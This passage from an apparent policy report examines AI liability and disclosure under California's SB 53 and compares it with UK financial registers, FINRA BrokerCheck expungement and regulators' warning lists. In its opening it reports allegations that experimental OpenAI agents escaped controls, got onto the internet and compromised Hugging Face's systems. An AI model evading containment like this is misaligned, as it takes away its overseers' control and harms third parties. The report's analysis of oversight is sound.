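The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This difference does not by itself establish deception. OpenAI misled people if it presented the 27 as a full count, but the case is weaker if it presented them as examples or found the others later. Most of the 80 may also have fallen outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident that developers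 must report.

In the nuisance claim, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with the safeguards of its public products removed, and so endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so a court could uphold it while finding that every public statement was accurate, or reject it while finding that OpenAI misled customers.

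OpenAI has conceded some of the facts underlying California's lawsuit but disputes the blame. In August it acknowledged that its experimental models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised both Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The state, however, says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

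Pusateri's argument may help OpenAI against the claim of unsafe conduct, because a court may hesitate to call a company reckless for failing to solve a problem that nobody has solved, but it does little against the claim of deception. If OpenAI knew that no lab could reliably control such models, it had more reason to be careful about what it promised.

California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, repayment of any money that OpenAI improperly obtained, and any profits from the alleged violations. Courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, and 400 violations at the maximum rate would match SB 53's $1 million penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties counted this way against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants.

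### Does liability make companies say less?

A company that faces penalties for false statements can avoid them by making sure its statements are true, or by making statements that nobody can prove false. A developer that promises to review every security alert within an hour risks a penalty whenever an employee takes ninety minutes. If it promises to review alerts "in a timely manner", the attorney general has to argue about what "timely" means. The incentive to be vague is especially strong under SB 53, because a developer that makes a precise promise in its framework can be penalized once for breaking it and again for claiming to have kept it.

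Research on the stock market gives this worry some support. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied 827 class actions in which shareholders accused companies of misleading disclosures. The companies tended to tell investors less after being sued. But much of what they cut back was voluntary, such as earnings forecasts, whereas SB 53 makes safety frameworks compulsory.

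SB 53 limits how much a large developer can withhold by requiring it to address every topic on the law's list and to report on its risk assessments whenever it releases a model. If the developer redacts anything, it must explain the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them where possible, and it must keep the full text for five years. A company that refused to disclose anything would face the same maximum penalty of $1 million as one that lied.

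These duties do much less to prevent vague claims, because the law lets developers choose their own wording. A vague statement can still mislead by what it omits, so a company that claims "robust monitoring" while monitoring almost nothing could lose in court. But proving that the claim was misleading would take far more evidence than proving that the company missed a one-hour deadline.

The frameworks written since SB 53 passed offer a little evidence. Days before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for it and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar split in May with its Frontier Governance Framework, which promises to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", a qualification one would expect from a company worried about enforcement.

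Splitting the documents may let a company keep its more ambitious promises where the state cannot easily enforce them. But SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a court could decide that the voluntary policy fits that description too. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies wherever the company makes them, so a developer that falsely said it had followed its voluntary policy could be liable for the statement even if the law did not require it to follow the policy.

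SB 53 cannot be the main reason frameworks are vague, because they were vague before it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which critics said did not guarantee any reduction in risk, came out five months before the governor signed the law. Companies have also weakened their promises because of competition. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would have to compare each company's commitments from before and after January 2026 line by line, ideally alongside those of developers the law doesn't cover.

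OpenAI does not seem very worried about the law. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company wanted SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. This is only weak evidence that liability does little to discourage disclosure, because OpenAI may have had other motives. One expert told Fortune that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead over competitors, and the company had good reason to look responsible a month after the Hugging Face attack.

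Liability for unsafe conduct may discourage honesty more than liability for false statements does. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups, including Public Citizen, are asking a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Much of their complaint's opening consists of the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". California likewise relies on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. Such statements can hurt the companies that made them even if they are true. A lawyer who reads these complaints might well advise a developer to stop publishing risk estimates and to count its incidents less carefully.

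Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by specifying what developers must disclose, so that a candid company would not be the only one giving its opponents evidence. They could require every large developer to report how many times it lost control of an agent, using a common definition, and penalize those that undercount. The Texas settlement with Pieces already does something similar, but only for advertised error rates.

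## How do financial registers show who is authorised?

A British financial firm's claim to be authorised is much easier to check than the safety claims over which American states are suing OpenAI. A firm needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the national regulator, before it sells regulated services in the UK. The FCA publishes a register of firms with this permission, so anyone can check the claim.

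The register is good evidence that a firm has permission, but much weaker evidence that its products are safe. More than 11,000 people put £237 million into one authorised firm whose bonds the FCA did not regulate.

### Permission before trading

The solicitor Veale (2017) explains in *FCA Investigations* that the "general prohibition" in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the UK, or purporting to, unless they are authorised or exempt. Regulated activities include taking deposits, selling insurance and advising people on investments.

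A firm applies for permission to carry out particular activities, so a mortgage broker's permission does not allow it to run a pension fund. FCA staff judge each application against minimum standards called threshold conditions. According to *The deterrence effects of the Financial Conduct Authority's authorisations activities* (Kennedy, Landzaat and colleagues, 2023), these cover whether the FCA could supervise the firm effectively, and whether the firm has appropriate resources, is suitable, and has a business model that fits the activity. The FCA also looks into the directors' backgrounds.

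About three quarters of applicants succeed. In the financial year 2022–23, the FCA granted 2,032 new authorisations and approved 1,387 "variations of permission", which firms need to change the scope of their regulated work. Authorised firms must keep meeting the minimum standards and send the FCA regular reports.

The public register shows which activities each firm may carry out. In December 2025 the FCA added the Firm Checker, a simpler version for consumers. A user looks up a firm, sees its contact details and reference number, and ticks the product or service on offer, and the tool then shows whether the firm has permission to provide it (Financial Institutions News, *FCA launches “Firm Checker”*, 2025). The tool also displays a green or red status bar, according to the law firm Spencer West's *FCA launches Firm Checker* (2025), which presents the tool as a response to long-standing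 complaints that the register is hard to use.

"Registered" means less than "authorised". The FCA's *How to check a firm or individual is authorised* (2023) explains that a firm that is only registered has met certain requirements but cannot provide services that need authorisation. If it fails, its customers are unlikely to get money from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which repays customers of many failed firms.

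### The crime of claiming to be authorised

Section 24 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000) makes it a crime for a person who is neither authorised nor exempt to claim to be either, "in whatever terms", or to behave in a way that is reasonably likely to give that impression. A firm that put the FCA's logo and an invented reference number on its website would probably commit this crime even if it never used the word "authorised".

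Accused people can defend themselves by proving that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The original explanatory notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* give the maximum penalty as six months in prison, a £5,000 fine, or both.

Prosecutors mainly have to show what the firm claimed and that it had no permission, which the FCA's own records should establish. They do not have to show that it cheated anyone or sold a dangerous product. OpenAI's statement that it complies with California's SB 53 is much harder to test, because it depends on private records and disputed wording. An honest developer can also easily misjudge whether it complies with a vague rule, a mistake that a firm could hardly make about its FCA authorisation.

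The test works because authorised status exists only if the regulator has granted it, but this also makes the test narrow. A firm could get permission honestly and start cheating its customers a week later, and it would still appear as authorised until the FCA found out and acted.

Section 24 also does not apply to authorised firms, so a firm with permission for one activity does not commit this offence if it uses its status to sell something else.

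### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) had permission for a limited kind of credit broking, which means introducing borrowers to lenders. Its main business was selling its own bonds to the public, supposedly to fund loans to smaller companies. Investors lent LCF money for up to five years in return for interest.

*Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* (Gloster, 2020), by the former judge who investigated the FCA's handling of the firm, concluded that issuing these bonds was not a regulated activity. LCF needed no permission to issue them, and the FCA had not approved them. When LCF applied to widen its permissions in October 2016, the FCA approved the application even though LCF's business plan put its revenue from regulated work in 2015 and 2016 at £0.

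By December 2018 LCF had raised more than £237 million from 11,625 people. It went into administration the next month. In February 2020 the administrators estimated that investors might recover as little as 25 percent of their money from its assets, which would mean a loss of about £178 million.

Gloster found that authorisation gave LCF a "badge of respectability" that played a crucial role in attracting investors. More than 1,000 people, mostly bondholders, wrote to the investigation, and a substantial proportion of the bondholders said they would not have invested if the FCA had not regulated the firm. They had lost money and many wanted compensation, so their answers may not represent all 11,625 bondholders. But LCF kept using its authorised status in advertisements for the bonds, which suggests it also thought the badge helped sell them. MPs on the Treasury Committee examined this "halo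 effect" in *The Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc*.

The register made the problem worse. Investors who looked up LCF found its entry hard to understand, and the entry contained no warning that an authorised firm might sell unregulated products. Careful investors who checked the register could therefore have ended up more confident than those who did not.

Some FCA staff made the same mistake. In June 2016 a caller told the FCA's helpline that a three-year bond paying 8 percent a year sounded too good to be true. The call handler looked up LCF, saw that it was authorised and said that this was "absolutely fine". The handler also told the caller that the compensation scheme would cover up to £50,000, which Gloster considered wrong because the scheme did not protect the bonds. The investigation found only a limited number of calls like this, and other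 call handlers urged caution.

The FCA also had warnings that it did not act on. One person called 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 with detailed concerns about LCF. The FCA's advertising team raised problems with the firm's promotions on six dates in 2016 and 2017, but handled each breach separately. When an allegation reached a supervisor in July 2018, the supervisor noted that it concerned "unregulated activities" and took it no further. LCF's narrow permission helped it in two ways, because it could advertise its status to all potential bond buyers while FCA staff treated the bonds as outside their responsibility.

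A second official approval had a similar effect. In November 2017 the tax authority, HMRC, approved LCF as a manager of Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs), which let people save without paying tax on the returns. Sales of the bonds rose significantly. Investors could now point to approvals from two public bodies, but neither had assessed the bonds. The bonds did not meet the legal requirements for the type of ISA that LCF advertised, and neither HMRC nor the FCA checked, because of a gap in how they divided responsibility.

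The FCA accepted all nine recommendations that Gloster addressed to it alone, including one that call handlers should not use a firm's regulated status to reassure people about its unregulated business. The Firm Checker should also help, because it asks users which service they want. If it had existed in 2017, a user who ticked the right kind of investment might have seen that LCF had no permission for it. But someone who stopped at a green status bar could still have been misled, and an ordinary saver might not have known which box described an unregulated bond. The FCA tells users that choosing an authorised firm with the correct permissions "won't remove all risk".

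### Clone firms

A fraudster can also pretend to be a firm that has permission. The FCA calls these impostors clone firms. A caller might give the name, address and reference number of a genuine investment company. A customer who looks up the number will find an accurate entry, but it cannot show whether the caller works for that company.

The FCA therefore advises people who are contacted unexpectedly to reply using the contact details on the Firm Checker, not the ones the caller supplied. This check defeats many clones because a fraudster can copy a firm's entry much more easily than they can answer calls to its real number. It works only if the listed details are current and customers know to use them.

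Clones commit the section 24 offence, but that may not help a victim if the police cannot find the people responsible. The FCA puts clones it knows about on its Warning List, a separate list of firms it believes are operating without permission. Customers of an unauthorised firm cannot use the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints, or the compensation scheme. They may have some protection under newer rules for people tricked into sending a payment.

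### Deleted complaints about American brokers

Some registers also show whether people have complained about those listed. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers, runs a free website called BrokerCheck. It shows each broker's jobs, qualifications and disciplinary history.

That history includes customer complaints that nobody has verified, and a complaint may name the wrong broker. FINRA therefore lets brokers ask an arbitrator to delete, or "expunge", an allegation. The arbitrator is supposed to agree to expunge a customer's complaint only if the claim was false, clearly erroneous or factually impossible, or if the broker was not involved in the alleged conduct.

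Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, identified 6,660 requests that brokers filed from 2007 to 2016 to delete allegations from their records, equal to about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms made in that period. Arbitrators approved 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. About 72 percent of the successful requests were unopposed, compared with about 25 percent of the unsuccessful ones. Most of the successful requests came after a settlement, when the customer had little reason to spend more time on the broker's record.

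Honigsberg and Jacob calculated that brokers with expunged complaints were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct in a given year. If arbitrators had deleted only baseless complaints, these brokers should have behaved much like brokers with clean records. The 3.3 figure may be too low. The average broker had a 0.7 percent chance of new misconduct each year, and a past expungement added 2.3 percentage points compared with a clean record. Unless brokers with clean records had a rate close to zero, the total rate for brokers with expunged complaints would be more than 3.3 times the average, and it could be as much as 4.3 times.

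The difference also lasted. Six years after a successful expungement, 3 percent of cleared brokers had new misconduct that year, compared with 3.15 percent of brokers whose earlier misconduct was still on the website. The deleted complaints would therefore have been about as useful a warning to customers as the ones that remained.

Arbitrators may still have decided some of these cases well, because a broker whose lapse was too minor to deserve a permanent record could be riskier than one who had never attracted a complaint. Honigsberg and Jacob tested whether deletion itself changed what brokers did next, using the fact that FINRA draws up its lists of possible arbitrators at random. Some brokers happened to receive a more lenient list, which made them more likely to have their records deleted. In borderline cases, brokers who won went on to have 0.31 more years with new allegations than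 brokers who lost.

These allegations include ones that the broker later also had deleted, and such repeat deletions account for much of the increase. Some of the increase could therefore come from brokers having learned that the process works rather than from worse treatment of customers. Being cleared also helped brokers' careers, making them 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm in borderline cases.

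FINRA has since tightened its rules, so arbitrators may now be approving fewer requests to delete complaints. But a customer who sees an empty disciplinary record on BrokerCheck still cannot tell whether nobody ever complained or an arbitrator deleted a complaint.

### Does having to apply deter bad firms?

A permission system can also keep harmful firms off the register by deterring some from applying. The FCA commissioned Kennedy and colleagues at the consultancy London Economics to estimate how often this happens.

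In July 2023 researchers surveyed 45 consultants who help firms apply to the FCA. The consultants estimated how many of their clients in the past year had given up, failed or made substantial changes to their plans, and how many of these would have harmed consumers if firms did not need authorisation. The researchers then used FCA figures to scale the answers up to the whole country.

They counted a firm as deterred if it gave up or changed its plans before the FCA knew about its application. They counted later changes as a direct effect of the FCA's work. The table combines their estimates for new authorisations and variations of permission.

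| What the firm did | Firms in a year | Share that would have caused harm | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never applied | 844 | 9% | Deterrence |
| Won approval after changing its plans, mostly before the FCA was involved | 630 | 9% | Deterrence |
| Applied, then withdrew or met a refusal | 329 | 4% | Direct effect |
| Won approval after changing its plans, mostly after the FCA was involved | 659 | 1% | Direct effect |

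The first two groups total 1,474 firms and the other two total 988, so about 1.49 firms had already changed course for every one that did so after contact with the FCA.

For the second ratio, the researchers multiplied the number of firms in each group by the share that would have caused harm. The rounded figures in the table give about 133 infringements that the process deterred and 20 that the FCA prevented directly. The published ratio of 6.6 uses unrounded figures.

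The ratio of 6.6 is fragile because it depends on very small percentages and on the consultants' opinions about what their clients would have done. If the share in the last row were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the ratio would fall to about 5. The consultants' answers also varied widely. On average, each had advised 3.7 firms that considered a new authorisation but never applied, but one consultant reported 50, about 30 percent of all such firms in the survey.

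Consultants also never meet fraudsters who don't consider applying, so the study could miss some of the most harmful people the law deters. But the consultants estimated that about nine in ten of the firms that never applied would not have harmed anyone, and some of those firms may have had good products that customers never got to buy. When asked directly, 23 of the 45 consultants agreed that the process deters harmful firms, and 18 agreed that it deters harmless ones.

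Neither ratio measures the effect of publishing a register. Firms gave up or changed their plans because they would have to satisfy the FCA. Consultants thought that harmful firms were especially likely to be put off by worries about their business model, checks on their directors and the threat of later supervision. The ratios might be much the same if the FCA vetted and supervised firms without publishing the list of successful applicants. To measure what publication adds, researchers would need to compare similar firms with and without a public entry.

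### Why AI registers have no equivalent status

Most AI laws do not require developers to get permission to release a model. Officials can therefore publish who has filed a form or signed a code, but not who is authorised to release a particular model. China's list of approved services is the main exception.

Lawmakers could copy section 24 and make it a crime to falsely claim to be on New York's register, and anyone could check such a claim in minutes. But the offence would not cover the claim "We comply with SB 53," which matters more to the public. No official has decided whether that claim is true, so no register has an entry to check it against. The offence also would not cover a developer that truthfully says it is registered and lets customers assume that the state has tested its models, much as LCF let investors assume that the FCA backed its bonds.

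The London Economics ratios are also poor evidence that an AI register would deter misconduct. British firms changed their plans because the FCA could refuse to authorise them, but a developer with weak safety testing can complete New York's disclosure statement without changing anything.

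## Do warning lists work?

Financial regulators publish warning lists, as well as registers, because people who sell investments without permission do not apply to join a register and many of their victims never check it. The lists name firms that regulators suspect. Nobody appears to have published a good causal study of whether these lists protect anyone. The existing evidence suggests that many listed firms keep operating for some time, and that most people who already own risky investments ignore official advice about them. Lists may do more good when banks and advertising platforms use them to block payments and advertisements, but the main support for this so far is a regulator's own claim.

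### From suspicion to an entry

The FCA finds some suspect firms by monitoring new websites. In the year covered by its 2025 annual report, it assessed 480,000 sites that might have been promoting financial services without authorisation and issued 2,240 warnings, according to Clifford Chance (2025). That is about one warning for every 214 sites, although many of the sites may have been harmless. According to the FCA's *Information on crypto-related alerts* (2026), 1,528 of its 2,329 warnings in 2025, about two thirds, concerned crypto.

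The FCA does not need to prove fraud before it lists a firm. It describes the list as showing firms that "we're concerned are working without our permission". For example, in a warning about a clone of Totally Money, an authorised firm, the FCA stated as fact that the clone was not authorised, but wrote only that it "believes that this organisation may be targeting UK customers".

This low standard is easier to defend than it looks, because the FCA can establish from its own records that a firm has no permission. The main thing it could get wrong is whether the firm is doing regulated business in the UK. A foreign broker with a licence at home and no British customers would have a fair complaint if it appeared on the list. But readers may not notice the uncertainty. The FCA's standard text for an entry, as quoted in Financial Reporter's *1 in 6 firms flagged as unauthorised by the FCA still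 trading*, first says that the firm "may be" providing services without authorisation, then a few lines later that it "is targeting people in the UK".

The FCA says that it adds firms "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline. Its yearly totals count warnings, so they do not show how long a typical firm had been taking money before the warning appeared. The FCA also does not explain on the list's page how a firm can get its name removed. A firm listed by mistake would presumably have to persuade the FCA or go to court. Entries can last for many years, and in 2023 the list still included Heartford Capital, added in 2006, seven years before the FCA took over from its predecessor.

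Italy's securities regulator, Consob, goes further. Since July 2019 it has been able to order internet providers to block the websites of unauthorised financial firms, and it has similar powers over crypto services under EU law. Consob's *Watch out for scams! Financial fraud*, a notice from July 2026, gives the exact addresses of six sites and states that investment services "were being carried out unlawfully" through them. This is a firmer conclusion than the FCA's "may be", and an order that cuts off a business should rest on one.

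Consob opened 529 inquiries in 2025, up from 341 the year before, and had 322 sites blocked, up from 200, according to *Consob*, a report on the regulator's annual figures by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. By November 27, 2026, the total since 2019 had reached 1,898 blocked sites, 268 of them involving crypto, according to Coinlabs' *Investimenti, Consob ordina l’oscuramento di 4 siti abusivi* (2026). Consob had therefore ordered 376 blocks so far in 2026, more than in all of 2025.

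Internet providers can take several days to carry out an order to block a site. Coinlabs warns that a site that still loads may already be under such an order, so Italian savers cannot take a working site as a sign that Consob has no objection to it.

### Banks, search engines and advertising platforms

A warning list protects people only if they are suspicious enough to search it before paying. Banks and advertising platforms can check every payment or advertisement against it, even if no one is suspicious.

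The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, launched the International Securities and Commodities Alerts Network (I-SCAN) on March 20, 2025, to bring together warnings from more than 150 regulators. Anyone can search the database, and companies can connect their own systems to it directly. In May 2025 IOSCO asked, but did not require, search engines, social networks and app providers to connect to it and to make sure that businesses buying advertisements were authorised and were not the subject of a warning.

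Buenaventura (2025), IOSCO's secretary general, said in *Keynote Speech on Financial Innovation in Capital Markets* that Google was using IOSCO's database, I-SCAN, in some countries to stop fraudulent advertisements. Banks could also use it to warn customers about to send money to a company that a foreign regulator had listed. Buenaventura called this "so much more effective" than asking investors to check brokers for themselves. That is plausible, because an automatic check also covers people who have never heard of a warning list. But Buenaventura gave no figures and was promoting IOSCO's own product. In its *2026 Work Program* (2026), IOSCO promises to promote I-SCAN further, but again gives no data on how many payments or advertisements it has stopped.

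The database is also incomplete, regulators contribute to it voluntarily, and each is responsible for its own warnings (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The standard of proof may therefore differ between entries. An automatic filter might treat a British warning worded "may be" the same as an Italian blocking order, and a firm that one regulator listed by mistake could lose its advertising and some of its payments in several countries. The firm would probably have to ask that regulator to withdraw the warning.

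Regulators also approach platforms about particular cases. In March 2026 Consob asked Meta to deactivate a Facebook profile advertising an unauthorised platform called "Renditix AI" (Consob, *Press release of 19 March 2026*, 2026). The FCA's work with technology companies led to the removal of more than 50 apps from the Google and Apple app stores in 2024 (Lunn, *Regulator closes 1,600 websites in financial crime crackdown*, 2025).

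The Alberta Securities Commission's *ASC warns scammers are manipulating investors to get around bank warnings* (2026) describes how fraudsters coach victims on what to tell a bank, lender or crypto platform so that it approves a payment it had flagged as suspicious. A bank that only asks customers whether they are sure may therefore stop fewer payments than one that refuses to pay a listed firm. But refusing would do more harm than asking when the listing is wrong.

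### Do listed firms stop?

In August 2013 the trade magazine Money Marketing looked up the firms in the FCA's 100 most recent warnings. It found that 74 had promoted themselves on a website and that 31 of those sites, or 42 percent, were still running. Private Banker International reported the results as a sign that warnings were not deterring anyone. The FCA was then a few months old and had published 142 warnings, compared with ten from its predecessor in the whole previous financial year.

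The check shows that a warning often fails to close a website quickly. It cannot show whether warnings deter firms, because fraudulent sites are often short-lived and the 43 that had gone might have closed anyway. Some of their owners may also have reopened under other names. Dixon's *Research Highlights Number Of Unauthorised Firms Operating Sites* quotes the solicitor Sarah Wallace, who suggested that the companies hosting the remaining sites might believe they were breaking no law, or might not expect the FCA to do anything drastic.

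Ten years later, a larger count by NordVPN, which sells internet privacy software, produced a lower figure. NordVPN checked the 1,717 firms that the FCA had listed in 2022 up to December 7 and found that 292 of them, or 17 percent, still had websites that were accessible from the UK. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Money Marketing's 42 percent leaves out firms that had no website, while NordVPN's 17 percent covers every firm on the list. If the 2013 figure also covered every firm, it would be 31 percent. Many of the firms NordVPN checked had also been on the list for longer, which gave their sites more time to disappear.

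The difference might also reflect the FCA's efforts to close sites. Nominet, which runs the UK's internet domains, can suspend one at the FCA's request but has no power over domains registered elsewhere. Mark Steward, then the FCA's head of enforcement, said in 2021 that most scam sites did not have UK domains. The FCA still gets many sites closed, although accounts of its 2025 annual report differ on the number. Lunn gives more than 1,600 websites for 2024, while Clifford Chance gives more than 3,000 domains for 2024–25.

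Other regulators close far more sites than they issue warnings about. Canada's securities regulators shut 11,728 malicious websites in 2025–26 and published 763 warnings, according to Lexpert's *Canadian Securities Administrators pulled the plug on over 10,000 malicious websites*. Australia's regulator removed 11,964 scam sites in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024, according to RegTech Analyst's *ASIC shuts down 12,000 scam sites as AI fuels fraud*. It blames AI for "supercharging" online scams. These totals measure regulators' activity. If a fraudster can open a new site in an afternoon, regulators could close a record number of sites while fraudsters steal a record amount of money.

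Blocking has a similar weakness. Consob's orders bind internet providers in Italy, so a blocked site can stay online elsewhere, and its owner can try another address. No published study seems to have measured whether Consob's blocks reduce losses or how soon blocked firms return. Researchers could start by checking whether copies of the blocked sites Consob has named have appeared at new addresses.

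### Do investors react?

In *Risk is in the eye of the investor*, Sobolev and Kallinterakis surveyed 99 crypto investors in the UK in October 2022 and 199 in the US in January 2023. They told the British group that the FCA advises crypto buyers to be prepared to lose all their money, and asked whether knowing this would affect their decisions. Seventy-five of the 99 said it did not or would not. In the American group, 125 of 199 said the same about advice from the SEC.

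Most of these people already knew about the advice, including 60 in the British group and 117 in the American one. British investors who dismissed it most often explained that they invested only small amounts. Some were happy to gamble, and others thought the FCA was telling them nothing new. A few distrusted the regulator's motives, and one wrote that the warning "makes me want to invest in crypto more".

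These answers are weak evidence about warning lists. The survey covered only people who already owned crypto, so it missed anyone whom official advice had persuaded to stay away. People also do not always report accurately what influences them. Most importantly, the advice was about the risks of a whole type of investment. Someone who accepts that Bitcoin might lose half its value could well decide not to send money to a fake broker after finding its name on an official list.

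The closest thing to a trial of warnings is a 2021 study by Ebers and Thomsen, which Sobolev and Kallinterakis cite. Warnings about some of the risks of cryptocurrency reduced demand among people who owned none but increased it among people who already owned some. If that result holds more widely, a survey of current owners would miss the people whom warnings help most, and a regulator could do some harm by sending everyone the same message. But this study, too, tested general warnings rather than warnings that name particular firms.

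A named warning may carry more weight. Many London Capital & Finance investors said they bought its bonds because the FCA regulated the firm, so at least some people care what a regulator appears to think of a company. A researcher would still have to test whether they care as much about official disapproval.

### Do markets move?

Two studies of crypto regulation seem to contradict each other. In *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, Feinstein and Werbach (2021) collected data on regulations around the world and examined trading activity at exchanges after important announcements, from new licensing systems to enforcement against fraud. Almost all their results were null, and they found no systematic evidence that regulation drives traders out of a country or attracts them to it.

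*Uncertain Regulations, Definite Impacts* (Saggu, Ante and Kopiec) found that the SEC lowered the prices of particular crypto tokens by naming them as securities, which meant that their sellers should have followed the rules for selling shares. On average, the tokens lost 5.2 percent in three days and 17.2 percent in about a month, compared with what the researchers would otherwise have expected. Trading also fell.

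The researchers measured how each token normally moved with Bitcoin, using a period that ended ten days before the announcement, and subtracted the predicted return from the actual one. For example, if a token usually rises by 1.5 percent when Bitcoin rises by 1 percent, and Bitcoin rises by 2 percent, the token's predicted return is 3 percent. If the token falls by 1 percent instead, its "abnormal return" is minus 4 percentage points. The researchers added up each token's daily abnormal returns and averaged the totals.

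The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. A trader who sells a token that the SEC has named might buy another on the same exchange. The first token's price would fall, but the trader would not have left the country and might be trading as much as before.

The falls in price could also have several causes. When the SEC calls a token a security, exchanges may stop selling it, as Coinbase did with XRP after the SEC sued the company behind it in 2020. Investors may then sell because they expect to lose access to a market, even if they learned nothing new about the token's quality. A warning list might not create that expectation.

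The 17.2 percent figure is less certain than a sample of 48 suggests. The researchers counted each token as a separate event, but the SEC named 31 of the 48 on just four dates. Anything else that moved the market around those dates would have affected many of the results together. Bitcoin is also an imperfect benchmark, because it was the only major cryptocurrency that the SEC's chair clearly did not regard as a security. If the announcements made traders nervous about every other token, the named ones would have fallen against Bitcoin even if naming them had made no difference. Comparing them with similar tokens the SEC had not named would help separate the effect of being named from that wider reaction.

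The study also leaves out many of the cases most like those on a warning list. The researchers found 117 instances in which the SEC had classified a token as a security, but could use only 48, partly because the others lacked suitable daily prices. They excluded BitConnect, for example, which US prosecutors have called a Ponzi scheme. A fake broker has no market price, so nobody could repeat this kind of study for most of the firms on the FCA's list.

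Saggu and colleagues also cite research on China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency trading, a much harsher measure than blocking websites. One study found that the whole market crashed by 41 percent after the ban, but another found that Chinese investors kept trading. Some determined customers would therefore probably get around a website block too. Blocking could still protect people who have simply clicked on an advertisement and may not be determined to get past it.

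A good study of warning lists would need to track payments to the listed firms. Researchers could ask banks how much their customers paid each firm before and after the warning. A fall in payments would not be enough to show that the warning worked, because regulators may list a firm just as complaints peak, when its income might soon have dropped anyway. But banks probably did not all connect to I-SCAN on the same day, so researchers could compare fraud losses at banks that had connected with losses at those that had not yet.

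### What it means when a firm is not on the list

The FCA warns that an unlisted firm may still be unauthorised, partly because unauthorised firms often change their names. An invented example shows how much a reader can learn from a warning list. Suppose 1,000 firms offer investments in a small country and 100 of them are unauthorised. The regulator has listed 60 of those 100 and no authorised firms. A saver who picks one of the 1,000 at random has a 10 percent chance of picking an unauthorised firm.

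If the saver then searches the list and does not find the firm, it must be one of the 940 unlisted firms, 40 of which are unauthorised. The chance that it is unauthorised is now 40 out of 940, or 4.3 percent. The search has cut the risk by more than half but has not come close to removing it.

The answer depends on how many unauthorised firms the regulator catches, and even more on where the saver found the firm. The table gives three versions of the example. In the third, all 1,000 firms telephone strangers, and half are unauthorised.

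| Firms the saver might choose | Unauthorised, out of 1,000 | Listed | Unlisted firms | Unlisted and unauthorised | Chance that an unlisted firm is unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any firm, with a fairly complete list | 100 | 60 | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
| Any firm, with a slow regulator | 100 | 20 | 980 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Firms that call strangers | 500 | 300 | 700 | 200 | 28.6% |

Like the regulator in the first row, the one in the last row catches 60 percent of unauthorised firms, but more than a quarter of the firms not on its list are unauthorised. People most at risk of fraud would therefore have the least reason to feel safe when they search for a firm and don't find it on the list.

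A register does this job better than a warning list. In the example, a complete register would list 900 firms, so a saver who searched it could avoid the other 100, except any that had copied an authorised firm's identity. A warning list still helps someone who searches for a firm's name online and would not think to check a register. It also gives banks a reason to stop a payment, which absence from a financial register does not, because many respectable businesses that receive payments are not on one.

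### Which AI companies would belong on such a list?

Warning lists are a poor fit for frontier developers. There are few of these companies, people interested in the subject already know their names, and they cannot disappear and reopen under new ones. OpenAI, for example, could not have escaped the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in by registering a new web address. Most AI laws don't require permission to release a model, so officials usually can't list a developer for lacking it. To list one for breaking its safety framework, they would first have to investigate what happened inside the company.

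Under the RAISE Act, New York officials could issue one narrow warning of this kind by naming any large developer that has failed to file a disclosure statement. They could easily confirm that the statement was missing, but might need more evidence to show that the company was large enough to be required to file one.

Sellers of AI audits are much more like the firms on the FCA's list. From January 2029, anyone who sells a covered AI audit in California without registering will break the law, and the state will be able to check its own register. Such a seller might be small, based abroad and unknown to its customers, and could change its name after a complaint. Insurers, investors and online marketplaces could automatically check a list of these sellers before accepting an audit report. Officials would have to be careful with borderline cases, because the law is not entirely clear about which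 outside evaluations count as covered audits. A research group named in a warning that it "may be" selling illegal audits could lose access to the developers it studies, even if the state later withdrew the warning.

Fake certificates are harder to target. Certifiers can legally work without accreditation, but a list could name those that falsely claim to have it. Charges like those against Delve would take a full investigation to settle, so a list quick enough to be useful might have to name the company before officials had finished.

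Customers would also be more likely to misread an AI list than a financial one. A British saver who doesn't find a firm on the Warning List can then check whether it is authorised. California's register of AI auditors will not let customers check an auditor's competence in a comparable way.

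## Does publishing penalties deter other firms?

Regulators publish penalties as well as warnings, partly in the hope that other firms will behave better. This seems to have worked very well in American workplace safety, where inspectors found far fewer violations at workplaces near a dangerous one that officials had publicized. But the improvement appeared only where unions were strong. A British study also found that share prices fell only when misconduct had hurt a company's own customers or investors. The most severe AI risks fall mainly on the general public, so publicity alone may not hurt a developer much.

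### How much publicity has to cost

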